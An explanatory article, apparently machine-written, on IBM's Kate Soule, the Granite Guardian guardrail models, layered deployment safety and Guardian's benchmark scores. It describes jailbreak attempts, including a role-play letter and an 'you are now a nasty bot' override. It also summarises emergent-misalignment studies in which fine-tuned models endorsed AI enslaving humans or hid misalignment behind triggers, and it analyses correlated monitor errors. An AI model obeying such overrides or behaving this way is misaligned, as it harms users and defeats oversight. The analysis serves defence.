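# Kate Soule on guardrail models, Granite Guardian and responsible enterprise deployment

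## Who is Kate Soule, and what is a guardrail model?

Kate Soule is director of technical product management for Granite, IBM's family of language models and companion models. She speaks for Granite in interviews, on IBM's podcast and in announcements of new versions. The family includes Granite Guardian, a line of guardrail models. A guardrail model is a separate model that checks another model's inputs or outputs and flags risks, such as a request for harmful material or an answer that its sources do not support. IBM (2024) introduced the first Guardian models on 21 October 2024, alongside Granite 3.0.

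A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. IBM publishes Granite's weights, so a company can run the models on its own machines. The weights are released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers. The company that puts a model into a working product or process is the deployer. Before release, developers usually give a model some safety alignment, which is training that teaches the model itself to refuse or avoid harmful requests. A guardrail model supplements that training, and the deployer can add one without changing the main model.

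### From consulting to Granite

Soule came to language models from business. According to her biography page at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, *Kate Soule*, she earned a bachelor's degree in statistics at Cornell and worked as a senior consultant in Deloitte's AI practice, building AI systems for clients. She then earned an MBA at MIT's Sloan School, where she researched how to explain the findings of AI and machine learning to nontechnical audiences. In her first years at IBM, according to an older IBM Research biography, she was a senior manager who led business strategy for the Exploratory AI team and ran the programme through which outside companies co-invest in the lab's research.

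Soule told Practical AI, a technology podcast, "I don't have a research background. I don't have a PhD." That is fair, though her IBM Research page lists one paper, from a 2023 conference, on routing, or choosing which of several language models should handle a query. She also told the podcast that she had spent most of her consulting years as a data scientist.

Her title changed around the time Guardian appeared. In October 2024 the trade news site Techstrong AI quoted her as program director for IBM's data and model factory, and the host of IBM's weekly podcast, *Mixture of Experts*, introduced her as a program director at IBM Research. By 18 December 2024 she was signing as director of technical product management for Granite. She used the same title some time after 8 December 2025, when she and a product marketing manager signed an IBM post about a report from the analyst firm Gartner.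 Other names appear on the Granite releases of 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* quotes two of her colleagues, and IBM Research credits its post of 25 August 2026 on Granite 4.2 to Mike Murphy and Kim Martineau. Her title is therefore certain up to the end of 2025, and her known remarks on guardrails, from 2024 and 2025, predate both releases.

Her role in Granite Guardian is that of a product manager. She explains what it is for and writes the announcements with Dave Bergmann, a staff writer at IBM. Soule and Bergmann (2024), in *IBM Granite 3.1*, covered two updated guardrail models along with the rest of the family, and they also wrote *IBM Granite 3.3* and *IBM Granite 4.0*. IBM researchers wrote the technical paper on Granite Guardian, and Soule is not among its authors. In an IBM podcast episode partly about Granite 3.0, Kush Varshney, an IBM Fellow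 who had worked on Guardian, explained how the guardrail models operate, while Soule discussed the whole family and its licence. Her statements are good evidence of what IBM's product side recommends to customers, but evidence of how often Guardian catches what it should has to come from the researchers' paper and outside tests.

### A staff assistant, step by step

Suppose a company gives its employees a chat assistant that answers questions from company documents and looks things up in personnel records. This system involves almost every important guardrail concept.

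An employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the company offers. The main model wasn't trained on the company's handbook, so the assistant's software first searches the handbook for the passages closest to the question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search step often uses a small companion model, called an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers that software can compare.

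Next the employee asks how many days of leave she has left this year. No handbook contains that, so the main model has to produce a function call (or tool call), a structured request to outside software such as a database. The call specifies the tool, here the personnel database, and fills in the fields it needs, such as the employee's name and office. The software runs the call and returns the record, which the model turns into a sentence. A system in which a model picks tools and uses them over several steps is usually called an agent.

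Now the things that can go wrong.

**A harmful request.** An employee asks the assistant to draft a message that will frighten a colleague into withdrawing a complaint. The harm is already present in the input, and the main model's safety alignment may be enough to make it decline. A guardrail model gives the company a further check, on the request before the main model receives it and on the draft before the employee sees it. It can also miss harmful requests or block legitimate ones. A personnel manager who asks how to respond to threats between two colleagues will use much of the same vocabulary, and a guardrail that blocks her stops her from using the assistant for a legitimate part of her job.

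After the main model declines, the employee tries a **jailbreak**, an input written to make a model ignore its safety training. He writes that the assistant is now a character in a play, that the character has no employer and no rules, and that the scene calls for a threatening letter. Soule gave Practical AI a blunter example, in which an attacker tells an agent that it is no longer Kate's agent and is now "a nasty bot" with a different job. A jailbreak enters the system at the same point as the plain request, but the check has to detect the attempt to override the model's instructions, since the harmful part may be disguised. If the input check misses it, the output check may still catch it, because a threatening letter usually has to be recognizable as one to be useful to the person who asked for it.

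An **ungrounded answer** can occur even when nobody means any harm. In this case, the handbook passage gives sixteen weeks of parental leave, but the assistant answers twenty. The main model introduces the error while writing, so checking the employee's question would not catch it. Such output is called a hallucination, meaning that it is made up or unsupported by its sources. It lacks groundedness, which means being supported by the documents the model was given. To judge groundedness, a guardrail model needs both the retrieved passage and the answer.

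A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the handbook is three years old and the company has since moved to eighteen weeks, "sixteen" is grounded but out of date, and comparing the answer with the passage won't reveal the error. The search step may also return the passage on sick leave, which is a failure of context relevance. Or the assistant may correctly explain how to apply for parental leave but never say how long it lasts, which is a failure of answer relevance. Varshney listed both among the problems Guardian can check for in a RAG system.

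On Practical AI, Soule gave an example of a wrong function call that fits the staff assistant. An agent needs her entry in the personnel database, and the conversation has established that she lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the agent fills in Cambridge in the United Kingdom, or invents a name, the database returns the wrong information and the agent carries on with no sign of an error. The check therefore belongs after the model writes the call and before the software runs it, and it compares the fields of the call with what the employee said. A filter for offensive language would miss this error because the call contains nothing offensive.

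A call can match the conversation and still be bad, as when an employee asks for her manager's salary and the assistant writes a correct request for it. Soule also raised this problem, noting that an agent may have access to everyone's personnel records while the person using it is allowed to see only her own. She treated it as something to address by designing models and agent software together. Ordinary database access rules would also stop the request, whether or not any model recognised it as a problem.

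The deployer decides what happens after a flag. The software around the assistant can block the message, ask the employee to rephrase, pass the case to a person or just keep a log. That software acts on Granite Guardian's output, which is essentially a yes or no on whether a stated risk is present. IBM makes Guardian by fine-tuning Granite, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. IBM Research says Guardian can run with any language model, not just Granite, whether or not the weights are open. Soule gave the example of a company that has deployed an OpenAI model and runs Guardian alongside it.

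### The record of her statements

Soule has not written a book or long essay on guardrails, so her views have to be pieced together from announcements and from her remarks in interviews and panels, most of them about a new version of Granite. Besides the items already named, the main sources are a second podcast episode (IBM's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BeeAI agents, Granite 3.2 and emergent misalignment*) and interviews with two analyst firms, Lopez Research's *AI with Maribel Lopez* and RedMonk's *Kate Soule on Granite 4.0 at IBM TechXchange 2025* (2025).

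| Date | Item | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Techstrong AI, article on Granite 3.0 | Trade news site |
| 25 October 2024 | IBM, *Mixture of Experts*, episode 26 | IBM |
| 18 December 2024 | Soule and Bergmann, Granite 3.1 announcement | IBM |
| 27 February 2025 | IBM, *Mixture of Experts*, episode 44 | IBM |
| 10 March 2025 | Lopez Research, interview | Analyst firm; no sponsor named |
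| About March 2025 | Practical AI, interview | Independent podcast |
| 15 October 2025 | RedMonk, video interview | Analyst firm; IBM sponsored the video |

IBM produced three of the seven items and paid for a fourth. The pages for its podcast carry a notice that the opinions are "solely those of the participants" and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Soule's remarks on the panel are therefore her own rather than IBM policy, whereas an announcement under her name on IBM's site is a company statement. The podcast is still not very independent of IBM, because on both episodes in the table every panellist apart from the host worked for the company, and much of the discussion was about products they had helped to build or launch.

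The outside interviews are less critical than one might hope. Soule gives her fullest account of Guardian on Practical AI, whose host, Chris Benson, is an AI engineer at Lockheed Martin with no evident stake in the product. But he introduced the subject by calling the idea "pretty cool", and he asked how IBM had come to build Guardian but did not ask how often it errs. Maribel Lopez spent a little over three minutes of her interview on governance and safety, according to the timings in her show notes. RedMonk's six-and-a-half-minute conversation covered the size, cost and openness of Granite 4.0 but not guardrails.

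## Where does Soule think safety checks belong in a deployed system?

Soule wants safety checks at several points in a deployed system, and she treats the main model's training as only one of them. On IBM's podcast in February 2025 she called for "a systems-based approach with multiple layers of safety checks", a practice she traced to more than fifty years of cybersecurity. Security engineers assume that any single defence will sometimes fail, so a company with a firewall still requires passwords, limits what each account can open and keeps logs.

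She made the same argument to Practical AI and acknowledged that other groups had released guardrail models before IBM did. IBM Research, which does a lot of security work, saw them as another layer to add. She said the layers have to handle both deliberate attacks and weaknesses in the model's own safety alignment. The show notes for *IBM Granite Models with Kate Soule*, her episode of *AI with Maribel Lopez*, describe safety evaluations and benchmarks as "table stakes", the minimum a buyer should expect, and list guardrails as the next topic.

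Soule calls Granite Guardian a "governance layer". It can work with any vendor's model because it needs only the text, which the deployer has even when the vendor keeps the model's weights secret. But Guardian may not catch errors equally well in every model's output, since models differ in how they write and fail.

### Varshney's second model

Kush Varshney had argued for a separate checker in October 2024, in the IBM podcast episode on the Granite 3.0 launch. He had worked on both the main model's safety alignment and Guardian, according to the transcript in Learning Library's *Granite 3.0 Launch at IBM Tech Exchange*. For the main model, his team wrote seed examples of many kinds of harm, generated synthetic training data from them and trained Granite not to engage. He said the 8-billion-parameter Granite model then beat its competitors on ATTAQ, a safety benchmark from his own lab.

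Even so, he argued that developers should do their best on the main model, knowing that "it's never going to be perfect", and have a second, independent model check it. His reason was that the range of possible attacks is practically infinite. A team can sort harms and attack strategies into categories and keep widening its coverage, but he called the work "a cat and mouse game".

This is a good argument against relying on the main model alone, but it also applies to Guardian, whose training examples are finite too. A second model helps only if its gaps differ from the first model's, so Guardian's value as a check depends largely on how independent it is from the main model.

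### The emergent misalignment discussion

Soule made her most detailed remarks on safety alignment on 27 February 2025, two days after the researcher Owain Evans announced the paper "Emergent Misalignment". Evans and his colleagues had found that training a model on one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The host, Tim Hwang, asked Soule whether this was "the triumph of the Guardian model". He suggested that developers may not be able to make a model safe by itself and may always need another one to watch it.

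Soule didn't quite accept the compliment. She said the need for layers was "important but independent", meaning she would recommend guardrails whatever the experiment had found. The other two panellists had already called for continuous adversarial testing and described alignment as fragile. Soule agreed and said the findings hadn't surprised her at all, because fine-tuning makes a model more brittle and its alignment easier to break. By contrast, the AI safety researchers whom the team surveyed before publication rated the actual results "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

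Jan Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and gave no warning. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a press release for the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, reports that the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The lower figure is a better guide to how often the effect appears, because the researchers picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure afterwards for their interesting answers.

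The experiment had two control conditions, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe in a follow-up study.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Flawed code, no warning | About 20% (chosen questions), 5.9% (larger set) |
| Secure | The same coding help | Sound code | Near zero |
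| Educational | Flawed code, for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | Near zero |

Soule rightly concluded from these controls that the user's stated purpose changed what the model learned. The flawed code was identical in two of the three sets, so the code alone can't explain the result. She described this as the difference between training a model to ignore its refusals and training it to stay helpful under a new definition of "helpful". Betley's team offered a similar explanation, that a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing bad code.

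Her summary departs from the study on two other points. She said that all of the fine-tuning, including the educational version, broke some of the safety alignment, but in the original tests neither the educational version nor the other control produced broad misalignment. She also said that training on malicious code "totally wiped out" the rest of the model's alignment, but most of the tuned model's answers were still acceptable, and it refused to give the researchers a napalm recipe. The Decoder quotes Evans as saying that the model "is not jailbroken", since it refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken version did.

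That last result also counts against her explanation. She reasoned that a model trained to override its refusals in one area will override them elsewhere, but the insecure set consisted of requests no model would refuse, such as "Write a function that copies a file". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the point more directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They took a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and fine-tuned it on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same fine-tuning. Since it had never learned to refuse, overridden refusals can't explain its misalignment. The researchers' explanation is that the training strengthens a "toxic persona" already represented inside the model.

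Later work partly supports Soule's claim that training on the educational control can do some damage, which the paper she was discussing had not shown. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found almost no misalignment under ordinary questions, but 7.1% when the questions resembled the training data. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also reports a small amount of misalignment in educational models after the researchers added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions.

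The same follow-up study supports her case for guardrails better than the original paper did. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code, with the insecure code making up a fifth of the data. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when told to reply in a code template. A company could test such a model, see nothing wrong and release it. A guardrail that checks every live answer might catch the failure when the trigger appears, if it can recognise that kind of answer. It would probably catch praise for Hitler more reliably than a subtle security flaw in code, and neither Soule nor Varshney mentioned insecure code when they listed what Guardian detects.

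### "Fine-tuning's life is limited"

Based on the discussion, Soule predicted that fine-tuning will have a limited life and that companies will find better ways to customise models. One approach she was hopeful about is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some groups of its parameters for each piece of text. Developers could reserve space in such a model and add a customer's parameters there without overwriting what the model had already learned. When Hwang asked whether people would look back on fine-tuning as history, she replied that "now it's all RL", meaning reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well.

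The forecast has not come true so far. Fifteen months later, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, still describe fine-tuning as standard practice. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on twelve open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Both are mixture-of-experts models with more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the result to size rather than design, but it shows that a mixture-of-experts design alone does not prevent misalignment.

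Adding parameters on top of a model doesn't prevent misalignment either. Schreiber and Goldstein used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in two large Qwen models after the same kind of training. Soule's idea of reserving whole sections of a model is different, and these experiments did not test it. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers in narrow fields. The shift from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning that Soule described would therefore not remove the problem, though she had not claimed that reinforcement learning was safe.

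Developers have less drastic remedies than giving up fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, they could avoid the misalignment by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples, but that repair may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that after 10,000 such examples, their GPT-4o model passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under a coding prompt.

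Four months after the Granite 3.0 launch, Soule warned that fine-tuning makes alignment easier to break. This is awkward for IBM, which encourages customers to customise its models. At the launch, Soule urged listeners to take the models and "customize 'em", preferably with their company's own data, and said the freedom to do so was the main attraction of the Apache 2.0 licence. She also told Practical AI that the true value of generative AI lies in building on smaller open models and customising them.

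The insecure-code result is weak evidence of a risk to Granite customers using an 8-billion-parameter model, since Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent effect in small models. However, they cite earlier work in which training on bad medical data misaligned an 8-billion-parameter model in up to 9% of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter one in about 42%. Most customers will not train on deliberately bad data, so another finding that Schreiber and Goldstein cite is more relevant. Even harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the ordinary, non-mixture design.

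A guardrail model is a sensible answer to this, and it helps the two halves of IBM's advice fit together. Fine-tuning the main model leaves Guardian's weights unchanged, so a customer who accidentally weakens Granite's alignment still has the original checker. Soule didn't make this point in the podcast, but it may be the strongest reason for a company that fine-tunes its models to take her advice. The company should still repeat its safety tests after each round of training, because the guardrail will miss things too.

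### How independent is Guardian?

Suppose the main model wrongly complies with 10% of harmful requests, and the guardrail misses 10% of harmful material. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 1,000 get past the main model. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the guardrail stops 900 of those and lets through 100, or 1% of the total. If the guardrail fails on exactly the requests that fooled the main model, it stops none of them and the figure stays at 10%. In general:

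share that gets through = main model's miss rate × guardrail's miss rate on what the main model missed

A guardrail that misses half the cases that reach it would leave 5%. A buyer therefore needs to know how well the guardrail catches the main model's failures, which its average benchmark score doesn't measure.

Guardian will probably make some of the same mistakes as Granite, because it is a fine-tuned Granite and shares most of what Granite learned in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is substantially higher between models that share a developer or base architecture, as Guardian and Granite do. Varshney's account shows that some of the same people worked on both models, so a kind of harm that his team failed to think of could be missing from the training of both.

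Buying the guardrail from another company reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that AI systems grading work against a list of criteria share errors across vendors and across two kinds of judge. These studies are a reason for doubt, but they can't supply a number for the formula because none of them tested Guardian on Granite's failures.

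IBM could best reply that the two models have different jobs. A jailbreak works by getting the main model to follow an instruction, whereas Guardian classifies the text as a jailbreak or not. A model trained to spot role-plays may flag one that draws the main model into character. Guardian can also check the finished answer, which didn't exist when the main model accepted the request and is usually harder to disguise. This kind of training could even make Guardian better than average on the cases that Granite misses, and then less than 1% would get through.

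That reply is plausible and testable. IBM or a customer could collect the harmful requests that a given Granite model answers, run Guardian on those alone and publish the result. Until someone does, the 1% figure is unproven, and the share of harmful requests that gets through both layers could be as high as 10%. Even a guardrail that overlaps with the main model can't let through more than the main model would alone, so there is still a case for having one. But it also adds false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests and the errors are unrelated, the two together block almost 4%.

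The "any model" claim also matters here, because Guardian probably has less in common with an OpenAI or Anthropic model than with Granite. A customer who pairs it with one of those models may therefore get more from the second layer. By the same logic, a cautious Granite customer might add a guardrail from another developer.

### Agents

For agents, Soule recommends more than putting a checker beside the model. She told Practical AI that an agent's developer writes instructions the user should never see, and that a tool may return data the user has no right to see, such as colleagues' personnel records in her example. Some instructions should also hold no matter what anyone types later.

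These requirements are hard for a language model to meet because the developer's instructions, the user's message and the retrieved record all reach it as one long text, and nothing in that text settles which part has authority. Soule proposes "codesign", in which IBM would develop the model together with the agent framework, the software that passes text between the user, the model and the tools. The framework could then mark some passages as protected or sensitive, and training could teach the model to respect the marks. Her team was working on this with the developers of BeeAI, IBM's open-source framework, though she withheld the details.

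The approach should make leaks and takeovers rarer, but it can't guarantee the "never" in her description, because a trained model follows its markings only with some probability and an attacker can keep trying. For the personnel records, ordinary database permissions are more dependable because they keep the forbidden record out of the model's input. This is consistent with what she told RedMonk in October 2025, that models are "no longer just the weights" and that a good system surrounds the model with ordinary software. She also recommended splitting an agent's work into smaller tasks for different models. Each handover between tasks is a natural place for a check, including the check on function calls that she singled out as new in Guardian.

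### Speed and cost

These checks take time and computing power, and a deployer who finds them slow will be tempted to switch them off. Soule treats efficiency and safety as separate requirements of a practical system, but she also wants guardrails to be fast. When she presented the February 2025 Guardian update on IBM's podcast, she stressed that the new version used far fewer parameters at a time, so that checks would run faster and users would wait less. She said it kept "the same functionality", which refers to what it can check for, not how often it is right.

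The savings add up in an agent. If an agent makes ten function calls to answer one request, checking the request, every call and the final answer takes twelve checks. If the agent has to wait for all of them, they add six seconds at half a second each, or 1.2 seconds at a tenth of a second each.

Whether an answer has to wait for a safety check depends on what the check is for. Soule often says that Guardian runs "in parallel" with the main model, and for incoming requests that can be literally true. The guardrail checks the employee's question while the main model starts on its answer, and if the guardrail finishes first, it adds no delay. But to block an answer, the software must hold it back until the check finishes. An output check can't start until the model has produced some text. Many chat products show text as the model produces it, so a user may read half of a harmful answer before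 the software deletes it.

A deployer can release the answer in short pieces and check each one first, which spreads out the delay but gives the guardrail less context. Or the guardrail can run in parallel and only record what it finds, which helps with audits and spotting repeat offenders but doesn't block harmful output. For a function call that sends an email or changes a record, the software has to wait for the check because it may have no way to undo the action.

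## How does Granite Guardian work, and how well?

Each Granite Guardian check is one yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a user's message contains violence. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe the method for version 3.0 in *Granite Guardian*. IBM has since reworded the prompt, but the current version works on the same principle.

### From text to score

Take one of the researchers' own examples, a user who types "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" The deployer's software puts that sentence into a template with four parts:

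1. An instruction that gives Guardian the role of a safety agent and names the message to judge, either the user's or the assistant's.
2. The text itself, between markers that separate it from the instructions. To check an answer, the software includes the user's message as well.
3. A written definition of the risk, also between markers.
4. A closing question that asks whether the message is harmful under that definition and allows only "Yes" or "No".

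Guardian then assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Several tokens can express the same answer, for example "Yes" and "yes", so the researchers add up the variants among the 20 likeliest tokens:

S(yes) = total probability of the tokens containing "yes"

S(no) = total probability of the tokens containing "no"

probability of risk = S(yes) / (S(yes) + S(no))

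Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.04, "No" 0.33 and "no" 0.03, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. The probability of risk is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. The deployer chooses the threshold above which the software flags a message. It flags the PIN question at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent messages. The sample code in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the documentation for the current version, reads only the yes or no, so a deployer who wants a different threshold has to retrieve the probabilities separately.

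In *What is Granite Guardian?*, Harkar gives IBM customers a rough guide: scores up to 0.3 are low risk, those from 0.4 to 0.7 need review, and those from 0.8 upwards call for a flag or restriction. Harkar also treats the score as a sign of how serious the risk is, which the formula doesn't support. A score of 0.95 for profanity means that "Yes" was far more probable than "No", but the swearing may still be mild. A score of 0.60 also doesn't guarantee that 60% of messages with that score are harmful. A deployer would have to check that against labelled examples.

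### What Guardian looks for

Padhi and colleagues define one general harm category and six specific ones.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Harm | Anything widely considered harmful, including risks outside the other categories |
| Social bias | Prejudice against people because of a shared identity or characteristic |
| Profanity | Swearing and crude language, but not slurs against groups |
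| Sexual content | Explicit material, but not ordinary talk about relationships |
| Unethical behaviour | Fraud, theft, abuse of power and similar conduct |
| Violence | Promoting or describing physical harm, including self-harm and threats |
| Jailbreaking | Attempts to get around a model's safeguards (user messages only) |

Deployers can also replace the definition with their own. In one of IBM's examples, a custom rule flags any message that contains personal information, such as a social security number.

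Three more checks cover RAG, and each compares a different pair of texts. The researchers use the example of a passage about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, which Jonas Mekas first showed on 16 July 1964 at the Washington Square Gallery. A user might ask when the film was first shown.

| Check | Texts compared | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Question and retrieved passage | The search returns a passage about Mekas's poetry |
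| Groundedness | Retrieved passage and answer | The answer gives 24 December 1922, Mekas's date of birth |
| Answer relevance | Question and answer | The answer names the gallery but gives no date |

A search for matching words would miss the groundedness error because Mekas's date of birth appears in the passage. The check has to determine what the date refers to.

Function calls raise a similar problem. In Soule's Practical AI example, an agent looks for her record under Cambridge, UK. IBM's documentation has a simpler case, in which a tool expects a field called "aweme_id" and the agent calls it "video_id". Ordinary software could catch that error by comparing the call with the tool's definition, but the Cambridge call would pass the same check because the field exists and the UK is a valid location. Guardian therefore receives the list of tools, the conversation and the proposed call,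 and judges whether they are consistent. If Soule had never said which Cambridge she lives in, Guardian would have nothing to compare the location with.

Soule presented this check as new in version 3.2, but the announcement she wrote with Bergmann says it was added in 3.1, in December 2024. She had told Techstrong AI at the 3.0 launch that the check was planned.

### Training data

For version 3.0, IBM hired people through DataForce, a data-labelling company, to label about 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Three people judged each pair independently. The paper lists 18 annotators of varied age, education and ethnicity, all in the United States.

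The first 7,000 prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Two older Granite models and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, generated the responses. For the next 1,000 pairs, the researchers picked cases that an early version of Guardian had scored close to 0.5, so that annotators worked on the examples that were hardest for the model to classify. The last 2,000 or so pairs were synthetic. The annotators agreed least about jailbreaking.

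The rest of the synthetic data had no human labels. Some of it consisted of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. These should reduce false alarms. The researchers also had Mixtral models write harmful requests from a list of topics and then rewrite them as jailbreak attempts. For RAG, they took public question-and-answer datasets and had a language model add wrong answers, off-topic answers and irrelevant questions.

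The researchers fine-tuned Guardian from both the raw and finished versions of Granite, and the finished version worked better. They suspect that its safety training had already taught it to separate acceptable from unacceptable text. They may well be right, but that would strengthen the doubt about Guardian's independence, because the guardrail would build on the same safety training it is supposed to back up.

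### Versions since 2024

| Version | Date | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | October 2024 | 2, 8 | First release |
| 3.1 | December 2024 | 2, 8 | Function-call check, longer inputs |
| 3.2 | February 2025 | 3, 5, 8 | Smaller models, stated confidence |
| 3.3 | By October 2025 | 8 | Optional reasoning before the answer |
| 4.1 | April 2026 | 8 | Better handling of user-written criteria |

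Version 3.2 added a label of "high" or "low" confidence to the answer, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Researchers made the 5-billion-parameter model by removing redundant layers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest model has 3 billion parameters but uses about 800 million at a time.

The current version is 4.1, which IBM Research describes as a direct replacement for 3.3. *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, which IBM Research published in August 2026, covers new language and speech models but no new Guardian.

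### IBM's own tests

Granite Guardian's main result in the 2024 paper is an AUC of 0.871 for detecting harmful content. AUC, the area under a curve that plots harm caught against false alarms, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. On the same public datasets, the best of Meta's Llama Guard models scored 0.841 and the best of Google's ShieldGemma models scored 0.772. Guardian's 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.782, below every Llama Guard model in the comparison.

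The comparison probably favours Guardian somewhat. The researchers ran ShieldGemma with only its "dangerous content" policy, although the tests covered many other kinds of harm. Some of the test prompts also come from HH-RLHF, the collection that supplied Guardian's training prompts. ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users of a chatbot, is a better guide to how Guardian handles new material. Guardian did very well on it, scoring 0.940, though the original Llama Guard scored 0.955.

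The paper's other headline figure, 0.854 for RAG hallucination, covers only groundedness, and Padhi and colleagues did not test the other two RAG checks. The figure is an average across nine datasets of summaries, dialogues and paraphrases. Guardian did well for a model that also has to detect violence and jailbreaks, coming second to MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model that scored 0.873.

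IBM Research's figures for later versions use two other measures. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items caught), and is high only when both are. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Version, without reasoning | Harm (F1) | Groundedness (balanced accuracy) | Function calls (balanced accuracy) |
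|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 8B | 0.79 | 0.709 | 0.64 |
| 3.2, 5B | 0.78 | 0.665 | 0.61 |
| 3.3, 8B | 0.81 | 0.761 | 0.74 |
| 4.1, 8B | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.79 |

Harm detection has hardly changed since 2024, but the function-call check has improved a lot. The check was weak when Soule promoted it in early 2025, and the 5-billion-parameter model did not do much better than guessing. IBM (2025) said that the smaller 3.2 models performed as well as 3.1. According to IBM's later figures, this was nearly true for harm detection but not for groundedness.

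Reasoning before the answer has not made Guardian more accurate overall. With reasoning switched on, version 4.1 scores 0.78 for harm, 0.764 for groundedness and 0.78 for function calls. Reasoning gives the deployer an explanation to read, but IBM Research warns that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The clearest gain in 4.1 is on user-written criteria. In a test with several formatting rules per request, balanced accuracy rose from 0.458 in version 3.3 to 0.844. Version 3.3 therefore did slightly worse than guessing on a task that IBM already advertised. Deployers also have to word their criteria carefully because, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *GraniteGuardian*, "yes" means that the text meets the criterion. Software that blocks on "yes" therefore needs criteria that describe violations, since a criterion such as "the answer is polite" would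 make it block polite answers.

### GuardBench and HarmBench

The best outside evidence for Guardian comes from GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets. Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, built it because developers had no standard way to compare guardrail models. They presented it in *GuardBench* in November 2024, a few weeks after IBM released the first Guardian models. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the public leaderboard, which went live in 2025. The best four scored 85% or 86%, and the best rival, from Nvidia or Meta, scored 82%. The tests include French, German, Italian and Spanish, although IBM had trained Guardian only on English.

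IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still cites the six places when presenting Guardian 4.1. The ranking predates that version, so it is evidence about the 3.x models. It also predates some of their strongest current rivals.

IBM reports that jailbreaks succeeded 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, against a Granite model paired with Guardian. The figure comes from *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, the IBM Research post that announced IBM's bug bounty. The post doesn't give a rate for Granite alone, so the figure can't show how much Guardian contributed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept the guardrail, models, attacks and judge the same, yet the guardrail's own share of the refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on details of the test that a results table would not show.

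IBM's other results suggest that Guardian's general harm check is only part of the reason for the 0.03% figure. IBM Research gives versions 3.1 to 3.3 an F1 of 0.80 on HarmBench prompts. All 239 of those prompts are harmful in the Guardian paper, so false alarms are impossible and an F1 of 0.80 means Guardian flagged about two-thirds of them. Some of the prompts it missed may be requests for copyrighted text, which the harm definition doesn't clearly cover. Either Granite's own refusals or Guardian's other checks must have stopped most of the missed prompts. The 0.03% also doesn't count false alarms, so a system that refused every request would score 0%.

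### Rival guardrails

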